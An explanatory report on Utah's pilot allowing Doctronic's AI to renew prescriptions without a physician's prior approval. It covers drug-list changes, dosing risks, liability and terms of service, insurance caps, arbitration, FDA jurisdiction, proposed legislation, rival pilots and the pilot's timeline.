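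A patient who had a heart attack would probably mention it when the AI asked about new illnesses, and the dispensing record might also show new heart medicines. But heart disease can develop with few symptoms, and doctors look for it with an electrocardiogram or a scan. The AI can't do either in a text chat, so removing the drug was sensible.

Apixaban is a harder case because both renewing it and refusing to renew it can be dangerous. Many people take it to prevent strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Too much of the drug can cause serious bleeding, but someone who runs out may have a stroke.

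The usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. Doctors halve it if at least two of the following are true:

- the patient is 80 or older
- the patient weighs 60 kg or less
- the patient's blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.5 mg/dL or higher

An 81-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 should get the full dose, because only her age counts toward a reduction. If her creatinine rises to 1.6 over the next year, the correct dose is half as much, even though she may feel the same and her prescription hasn't changed. The AI can find out her age and ask her weight, but it needs a recent blood test to know that the dose is now too high. Asking her about bruises and bleeding would help only after the bleeding had started.

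Turning her away without medicine would also be a mistake. It would be better for a physician to arrange a short supply and a prompt blood test. The Office's proposal is fairly close to this, with a 30-day first supply and a visit that includes a kidney check. But it would also require lab results before the drug is released, so the AI would have to refer patients who lack them to a physician quickly.

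Making these proposals means conceding much of the board's argument about these medicines. A physician visit with a blood test is the kind of reassessment the board wanted, though at intervals rather than before every refill.

They also support the board's complaint about consultation. According to the Office, several Utah physicians or pharmacists reviewed the list before the launch, and the state removed the medicines they considered too risky. Flecainide stayed on the list, and the Office proposed removing it only after board members criticized the list in public. This suggests that consulting the board earlier would have made the pilot safer.

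### What the state changed

The Office has since confirmed in its FAQ that it removed flecainide. It also removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines, which hadn't been among the proposals in May. Butalbital can cause dependence, and some products containing it are controlled substances, so it was an odd choice for a list that was supposed to exclude them.

The outcome of the other proposals is less clear. The State of Utah's slides mention a clarified process for "certain drugs", which might refer to the new checks for blood thinners, prednisone and chlorthalidone. The Office doesn't appear to have published the final rules for these medicines or announced that it removed any of them.

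The Office did publish a change to the rule for leaving Phase 1. Originally, the pilot could advance once Doctronic had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, and the Office still has to approve the move.

The new rule is an improvement for the riskier drugs. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly low-risk medicines could have qualified the blood thinners for less supervision. If the new groups match the nine classes on Doctronic's list, the five clotting medicines will need 250 renewals of their own. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in total in the first nine months of 2026, so a physician will probably be checking blood thinner renewals in advance for some time.

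### Where other doctors stand

The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' organization, has warned against AI prescriptions, according to Axios. At the June meeting, Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the board that her organization doesn't believe AI should replace care. Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the Office in May to support the board's call for a suspension.

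The American College of Physicians accepts that AI can help with routine administrative work, but it opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It argues that agreement between the AI and physicians isn't enough to show that the AI can safely work alone with all kinds of patients, and it wants evaluations to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. It also warns of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

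Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the state should suspend the pilot and redesign it. He thinks it could harm patients and still produce data too poor to be useful.

Some physicians are more favorable. Oskowitz, who has an interest as Doctronic's co-founder, told the Associated Press that he imagines AI taking over many routine tasks, including ordering and interpreting tests, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. Mark Sendak, a physician who runs a health AI company, told the medical board that the sandbox model helps balance regulation, and he advised having front-line clinicians work with the technology themselves. Sendak isn't independent either, since he belongs to the Office's healthcare AI advisory group.

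Outside that circle, N. Lance Downing of Stanford has said renewals aren't necessarily risky. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania isn't opposed to AI prescribing in principle, but he wants AI to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a license. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) called the pilot "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

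Most of these physicians could probably accept an AI that prepares renewals for a doctor to approve. They and the Office disagree mainly about how much evidence Utah needs before it drops the doctor's approval. The Office argues that it needs the pilot to produce that evidence, but Phase 1 could produce much of it. Independent physicians could compare the AI's recommendations with patients' full medical records and count the problems it missed, while doctors still review every prescription before it is sent.

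## Who is answerable if a renewal is wrong?

A Doctronic physician is formally responsible for every AI renewal in Utah, including any that no physician has looked at. Doctronic may also be liable for faults in its AI, but courts haven't settled that question. Since May 2026 the company has dropped the harshest parts of its terms of service for renewals, including a $200 cap on damages. An injured patient would still usually have to go to arbitration instead of court. The patient also couldn't recover more from the company than its insurance limit, which it doesn't appear to have disclosed.

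### When a doctor makes the mistake

Suppose a doctor renews a heart medicine without noticing that the patient has started another drug that interacts with it. If the combination injures the patient, the patient can bring a malpractice claim. They have to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, did something a reasonably careful doctor wouldn't have done, and caused the injury as a result. The doctor's malpractice insurer normally pays for the legal defense and any compensation. The patient can also complain to the state's licensing authorities, who can restrict or revoke the doctor's license.

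Many such claims fail, but the patient at least knows whom to bring them against, which is less clear with an AI renewal. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it's uncertain whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts haven't worked this out, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

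A company can settle much of the question of who is answerable in advance by accepting responsibility. Digital Diagnostics makes an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. According to the 2021 commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, the company assumes liability for the AI's performance, as the American Medical Association recommends in its policy on AI. Doctronic's arrangement is more complicated.

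### Who is involved in an AI renewal

Under Doctronic's current terms, each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine" by the physician named on it, whether or not that physician reviewed it. An injured patient could therefore have a malpractice claim against the physician. But in the agreement posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the licensing division promises not to discipline physicians solely for being the named prescriber, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly.

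The protection may not cover a physician who reviews a renewal carelessly, because that physician has done more than lend a name. If so, physicians who review renewals would have less protection from discipline than those who don't.

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. But the terms describe a renewal as the physician's practice of medicine, so the company could argue that a wrong renewal was the physician's mistake. The physician could reply that the AI made the decision.

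Pharmacists have their own professional duty to question an order that looks unsafe. Doctronic must tell them when a renewal comes from an AI. The pharmacy isn't a party to Doctronic's terms, so the company's cap on damages doesn't apply to it.

**The state.** Doctronic agreed to bear the cost of claims against the Office and the licensing division that arise from Doctronic's work. Governments also generally have some immunity from lawsuits over licenses and similar approvals.

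**The patient.** Patients have to answer the AI's questions truthfully, and they accept the terms of service before they start.

### What Doctronic changed in its terms

In its May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to three parts of the terms. The table compares those parts with the terms in force in November 2026.

| Subject | Terms in May | What the Office proposed | Terms in November |
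|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove the clause and don't replace it | No such clause for renewals |
| Doctor-patient relationship | The service doesn't create one | Delete this denial for renewals | The patient has one with the named physician |
| Cap on damages | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Don't apply the cap to renewals | The limits of the applicable insurance |

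At the advertised price of $4 per renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the old cap above $200.

The Office argued that these clauses didn't fit what the service does. It wrote that Doctronic, through its AI, was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure in conventional practice". It also worried that the company could use the disclaimers in a lawsuit to limit its duty of care.

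The Office wanted similar changes to several other clauses. One concerned having a primary care physician, and another seems to have barred users from relying on the AI unless a physician promptly reviewed its answers. Neither made much sense for a renewal service meant partly for people without a regular doctor. They could also have let the company argue that an injured patient had broken the terms by using the service as intended.

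By late June, Doctronic had exempted renewals from those clauses and made the three main changes. The June version also exempted patients with malpractice claims over renewals, in most cases, from having to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses from a claim. In the November version, the company clarified that this exemption includes errors in the AI process and negligent design of its technology.

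The terms still exclude punitive and "consequential" damages "to the extent not prohibited by law". Courts sometimes award punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Consequential damages are losses that follow indirectly from a mistake. The company might argue that these include the wages a patient loses while recovering, though a court or arbitrator might disagree.

### What is known about the insurance

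Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. According to Fortune, the company says this holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. Medical Economics attributed a similar description to company officials. Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group, discussed the insurance in an article on how the pilot "covers safety bases".

Courts and legislatures set the legal standard for an AI, and an insurance policy only determines what the insurer pays if the company is liable. The insurance is still useful because a young company might not have enough money to compensate someone who is seriously injured.

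Doctronic doesn't appear to have published the policy or named the insurer. An injured patient would want to know:

- how much the insurer will pay for one claim, and for all claims in a year
- whether the policy covers renewals that no physician reviewed
- whether the named physicians share the same coverage
- whether legal costs reduce the amount left for compensation

The agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient "financial resources" but doesn't appear to require insurance or set a minimum amount. This matters more now that Doctronic's insurance caps its liability, because a smaller policy would lower the cap.

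### How a company can be insured and still owe almost nothing

Liability insurance generally pays what the policyholder legally owes. A waiver or cap reduces that amount, so a company can have a large policy that pays an injured patient very little.

Suppose a bad renewal costs a patient $300,000 in hospital bills and other losses, and Doctronic has $1 million of insurance coverage. Under the old terms, if a court had enforced the cap, Doctronic would have owed $200, and its insurer would have had to pay no more than that. Under the current terms, the patient could recover the full $300,000. If the coverage were only $250,000, the patient would be $50,000 short.

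A court might well have refused to enforce the old cap, because courts in many states reject agreements that release medical providers in advance from liability for negligence. But the cap could still have discouraged claims, because malpractice lawyers often work for a share of the compensation and few would take a case that might bring in only $200.

The new cap could cause a different problem if many patients are injured. It limits the company's "aggregate liability" for claims about renewals, but it's not clear whether the limit applies to each patient's claims or to all patients' claims combined. If a software fault cost ten patients $300,000 each and they had to share $1 million, they would get an average of $100,000 each. This is a greater concern with an AI than with a single doctor, because the same fault could affect every patient who takes a certain combination of drugs.

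### Which rights patients keep

The state's agreement expressly preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by Doctronic's AI, so the company can't use the agreement as a defense against an injured patient. But the agreement doesn't stop the company from restricting the patient's rights through its own terms.

Those terms send most disputes to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. The patient must first contact the company and give it 30 days to respond. Small claims can still go to court. The patient can't join a class action, so people injured by the same fault would each have to bring a separate case.

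Patients can opt out of arbitration by sending written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. A new user with a 90-day supply of tablets could miss that deadline before any harm appears. Patients who opt out would still face a clause choosing New York law and courts, which is inconvenient for someone in rural Utah.

Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, and Doctronic must pay any costs that would make it prohibitively more expensive than going to court. But arbitrators' decisions are hard to appeal and usually private, so one patient's case may not help the next patient. In its memorandum, the Office didn't propose removing the arbitration clause.

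Patients may also struggle to get evidence, because the agreement relaxes the usual duty to give them their records. To prove a mistake, a patient would need to know what the AI asked, how they answered and which drugs were in the dispensing record.

This information should be in the log of decisions Doctronic promised to keep. The current terms suggest that the company keeps renewal records after deleting a user's account. A patient could request the log as evidence during a dispute. Federal privacy law may also give patients a right to copies of records the physician group holds, since the agreement doesn't waive any privacy laws. But it would be simpler if the agreement required Doctronic to give patients their renewal records on request.

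### What the two JAMA-journal commentaries argue

Mello raised the problem of accountability in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. She thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford FSI, but she wanted a clear accountability framework. The terms disclaimed liability for harm, which left it unclear who would be responsible for errors. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* also noted that there were no plans to publish the findings of Doctronic's own evaluation.

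Events have partly overtaken these criticisms. Utah published some results in May, and Doctronic rewrote the terms soon afterwards.

Jaiswal and three colleagues made a broader argument in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, which *JAMA Internal Medicine* published on August 31. As Nonalgorithmic summarizes it, responsibility for an ordinary renewal rests with a named clinician, who holds a license, answers to a board and has a malpractice insurer. Responsibility for an automated renewal is spread among the company that built the AI, a physician who may have checked only earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, who accepted the terms of service.

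They also reported that the terms deny a doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. For renewals, the denial was out of date by the time the article appeared, and Doctronic had replaced the $200 cap with the insurance limit. Nonalgorithmic repeated the description in November without mentioning the changes. The terms still required individual arbitration.

The broader argument doesn't depend on the old terms. Naming a physician makes responsibility easier to trace on paper, but that physician may know nothing about the patient's case. Still, involving several parties isn't necessarily bad for patients, because more than one of them may be liable and insured. Ordinary malpractice cases can also involve a doctor, a hospital and a pharmacy. The difficulty is proving which party made the mistake.

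Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have replied directly to either commentary. The Office came closest in its memorandum, where it largely agreed with Mello about the terms.

### An example: the AI misses a drug interaction

Chatbots sometimes miss dangerous drug combinations. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, and verapamil, a heart and blood pressure medicine.

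Suppose the pilot has reached Phase 3, and Ruth, the invented patient who takes lisinopril, asks for a renewal. Three weeks earlier, another doctor started her on spironolactone. The drug appears in her dispensing record, but the AI doesn't flag it and sends the renewal to the pharmacy without a physician's review. A month later, her potassium rises so high that it disturbs her heart rhythm, and she spends a week in the hospital.

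Doctors sometimes prescribe these two drugs together, but they monitor the patient's potassium. Ruth would therefore have to argue that a careful prescriber would have checked for a recent blood test before renewing the lisinopril. Doctronic promised in its proposal to review each patient's other medicines for harmful interactions, which would help her case.

| Whom Ruth could pursue | Her argument | Main obstacles |
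|---|---|---|
| The named physician and the practice | Under the terms, the renewal was that physician's practice of medicine | The physician never saw her request, so she may have to show that the protocol was careless |
| Doctronic | Its AI had the relevant record and missed the interaction | Arbitration, the insurance cap and a lack of court decisions about similar AI |
| The pharmacy | The pharmacist should have noticed the combination | If she used two pharmacies, this one may not have known about the spironolactone |
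| The doctor who prescribed spironolactone | That doctor should have checked her other medicines and ordered a blood test | The doctor may have ordered a test that she missed |
| The state | It allowed the AI to renew prescriptions | Government immunity |

Ruth probably couldn't hold the company that made the lisinopril liable. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug maker can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the prescriber instead of the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician than when it advises patients directly. Ruth's renewal falls between the two, because it carries a physician's name but no physician considered the warning in her case.

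Ruth would also have to prove that the renewal caused her injury. Doctronic could argue that the other doctor created the danger by adding spironolactone, and that Ruth would have kept taking lisinopril anyway. Ruth would answer that the AI should have sent her to a physician, who would have ordered a test in time.

Her case would be weaker if the missed drug were ibuprofen from a supermarket and she had forgotten to mention it. Doctronic could say its AI asked and she gave the wrong answer. The exemption from indemnification doesn't cover patients who knowingly give false or materially incomplete information, or who materially breach the terms. She didn't knowingly hide anything, but a separate clause forbids giving "false or incorrect information" even by accident, so the company might call her mistake a breach. The terms don't require her to pay for the company's own negligence, though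 an arbitrator might reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

Ruth would have a simpler case if the same thing happened in Phase 1. A licensed physician would have approved the renewal before it went to the pharmacy, and she could ask why that physician hadn't noticed the spironolactone.

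## Can Doctronic take AI renewals beyond Utah?

As of early December 2026, Doctronic doesn't appear to have signed an agreement for AI renewals in any other state. It has talked to regulators in Arizona and shown interest in Texas and Wyoming, but each state would have to waive or change its prescribing rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also decide that the AI is a medical device. In Utah, Doctronic's first 12 months ran out in October, and the state has admitted competitors, some on stricter terms.

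### What the company wants

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the group that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, to the list of medicines once the system has proved safe and effective. Utah could allow this by amending the agreement in writing. So far, the list has only become shorter, with the removal of flecainide and butalbital.

GLP-1s would suit the service less well than blood pressure tablets, because patients usually start on a low dose and increase it in steps over several months, and Doctronic's AI can't change a dose. It could renew the drug for people who have settled on a dose, but the rest would still need a clinician. Michelle Mello, the Stanford health law professor, considers most of the current medicines low risk, but she warned in the Marketplace story about "scope creep", in which a state agrees to one use of AI and soon accepts a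 much larger one.

Doctronic also wants contracts with health systems, and said its latest funding round would help pay for that work. Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's broader AI effort, but neither appears to have announced a contract with Doctronic.

### Arizona, Texas and Wyoming

In January, HLTH (2026) reported that Doctronic was in discussions with regulators in Arizona and Texas. Marketplace later named Arizona and Wyoming. By about August, Pavelle was saying only that the company had talked to regulators in Arizona, and he mentioned Texas and Wyoming as states with programs like Utah's. Arizona is therefore the most likely next state, but the talks there could be anything from a couple of meetings to a draft contract.

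All three states have shown some willingness to relax rules for AI. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in January that Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes and that Wyoming was preparing one. But a sandbox helps Doctronic only if the people running it can waive medical licensing rules. In Utah, the head of the licensing division also had to sign. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), a law firm's note on the board's protest, says authority over clinical AI is unsettled in Arizona, Texas and Delaware, and suggests that similar disputes could follow there.

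### Why each state has to agree

The contract posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the AI renew prescriptions only for Utah residents, through pharmacists licensed in Utah. If Ruth, the invented patient who takes lisinopril, moved to Arizona, the AI could no longer renew her prescription. A Doctronic physician licensed in Arizona could still renew it in a $39 video visit.

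Doctronic already has much of what it needs to operate in other states, including physicians in all 50, but it lacks permission there to let the AI decide without them. It might be able to offer a version of Phase 1 in those states sooner, with the AI preparing each renewal and a physician approving it, because a licensed person would still make the decision. The physicians would have to follow each state's telehealth rules, which may require more contact with the patient than the Utah pilot does. This version would also save physicians little work.

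### Does the FDA have a say?

Federal law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A law passed in 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. In Phase 1, Doctronic could argue that its renewal AI qualifies for this exemption, because a physician reads the case before approving it. That argument would be much harder to make in Phase 2, when the AI's decision can go straight to the pharmacy.

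According to the Associated Press, Doctronic's executives argue more broadly that the AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA doesn't license doctors or decide whether a particular patient should stay on lisinopril. By this argument, if renewing a prescription is a doctor's task, it remains a state matter when software does it. The company's terms of service fit this position, describing each renewal as the practice of medicine by the physician named on it.

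The same activity can fall under both kinds of law, which weakens this argument. Diagnosing eye disease is also the practice of medicine, yet in 2018 the FDA authorized as a medical device an AI that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. A state can decide who may prescribe while the FDA decides whether the software is safe enough to sell. This division also makes practical sense because a fault in one program could affect patients in every state where the company operates. Some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's activities already fell under the FDA's authority.

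The executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said, though the company's best-known service exists because of a regulatory waiver. HLTH had reported in January that Doctronic had engaged with federal health officials, but didn't specify which agency or what they discussed.

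Utah hasn't settled the question either. Its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits and lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ask to see them. The Office also says in its FAQ that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority over software and devices.

The FDA seems unlikely to intervene for now. A spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was committed to "encouraging medical innovation", and the Associated Press reported that it planned a hands-off approach under the current administration. Pavelle also points to a federal research program, Advocate, that is funding AI agents to manage heart disease. But none of this exempts Doctronic from FDA regulation, and a later administration could take a stricter view after the company had expanded to several states, when complying would be much more expensive.

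Federal drug law separately requires that a prescription come from a practitioner "licensed by law". States decide who is licensed, but Utah has only promised not to enforce some of its rules and has not licensed the AI. The physician's name on each renewal therefore matters for federal law as well as for malpractice claims.

### Bills that could help or restrict Doctronic

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would address the licensing problem by letting an AI count as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA authorized it. That would help Doctronic, but it would also hurt the company, which would then clearly need the FDA's approval.

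Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to a newsletter from Hooper Lundy & Bookman. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft in October 2026 under which Medicare would test paying for AI that does clinical work independently, according to Nonalgorithmic. Medicare patients often take several long-term medicines, so Medicare payments could eventually bring Doctronic much more income than a $4 fee.

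Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently instead of granting temporary waivers. The Associated Press found that many of the bills followed a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a version of that template from August, would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what medical AI may do. The institute says this would keep professional "turf wars" out of safety decisions. The requirement would also make it harder for regulators to respond to a real safety problem.

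The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, posted a similar proposal as a draft for its members to debate. The *Clinical AI Services Act* would recognize autonomous AI services as a type of healthcare provider.

Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. The Associated Press did not describe him as an investor in Doctronic, and the company hasn't named him as one. His connection is through the bills, which would help Doctronic's competitors as much as Doctronic.

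Utah's draft law is much more cautious. The Office wrote it with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session, posted it on November 24, and called it "not set in stone". Phases 2 and 3 would still require a temporary mitigation agreement, but an AI that only makes suggestions to a licensed provider, as in Phase 1, could probably operate without one.

The draft could also affect Doctronic's plans to sell to hospitals. Anyone who controls an AI that acts before review, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that the text doesn't rule out counting a hospital as a controller if it configures the system. A hospital's lawyers would probably want Doctronic to accept that risk in the contract.

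### The rivals Utah has admitted

Legion Health was the next company Utah allowed to use AI for renewals, in its case of psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot and August AI runs the refill pilot.

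| Company | What its AI may do | Before physicians stop approving each prescription in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 medicines | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group; the signed agreement sets no target for agreement with physicians |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as antidepressants | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne in adults and start creams or gels | Hundreds of cases, with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops |
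| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Benchmarks in its own agreement |

Legion's drug list is much narrower than Doctronic's and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. Its AI must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania, or who is pregnant. A comparison of the two companies by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists a second target for Legion. Before the company can move to random sampling, physicians must review its next 1,000 decisions after they are made and agree with more than 99% of them.

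To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. Doctronic's May results suggest it would fail that standard. The first physician agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, which would mean more than 20 disagreements in 250, and even the higher figure of 97% would fall short. But psychiatric renewals might produce fewer disputes than Doctronic's wider mix, and the state may count agreement differently for each company.

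Nolla's AI can start new treatments, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. In return, Utah restricted it to low-risk acne medicines applied to the skin, and two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A serious adverse event would return the whole service to full physician review. The subscription starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

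Nolla's contract also differs from Doctronic's in ways that suggest the state learned from its first attempt. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed with Nolla and the licensing division, bars Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for medical harm caused by the AI. Doctronic's original agreement had no such clause, and the company's terms of service still cap damages at its insurance limits. Nolla's 12 months begin when its service launches, whereas Doctronic used up about two months of its first term before opening to patients. Nolla may also publicize its pilot without written approval, as long as it doesn't imply state endorsement.

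Doctronic's lead is therefore mostly in experience. It has data from several hundred renewals and has already dealt with the state's objections to its medicines and terms. That may help persuade regulators in Arizona, but Legion and August AI can now collect the same kind of evidence. If Legion meets its targets, it will have stronger evidence than Doctronic that its AI agrees with physicians. Nolla may be the first to show whether an AI can safely start a treatment rather than renew one.

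### What happens now that the first 12 months are over

Doctronic's first 12-month term ran from the signing of the contract rather than the launch, so it ended in October 2026 instead of around the turn of 2027.

To continue, Doctronic had to request an extension by about September 24, and the Office had to grant or deny it before the term expired. The contract allows one extension, which would run to October 2027. The amended sandbox law now permits a second, which would run to October 2028, but the parties might have to change the contract first.

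The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* page lists an October 5 release about the new pilots but, through November 4, no release about a Doctronic extension. The pilot was apparently still running on December 1, however, so the Office has probably extended it. The Office must report its current agreements to the legislature before November 30 each year, and that public report should show the new end date.

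Without an extension, Utah's ordinary rules would apply again. The AI could no longer authorize renewals, and patients would have to go back to their clinics or see a Doctronic physician.

Even with two extensions, Doctronic could run out of time. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, or at most 67 a month on average. Each medication group must reach 250 prescriptions, which makes 2,250 in total if the groups are the nine classes on Doctronic's list. At that pace, reaching the total would take at least 34 months from January 2026, and the less popular classes would take longer. That would be about the end of October 2028, just after the second extension runs out. Under Utah's draft law, the AI could then send renewals without prior review only if the state allowed Doctronic a new agreement.
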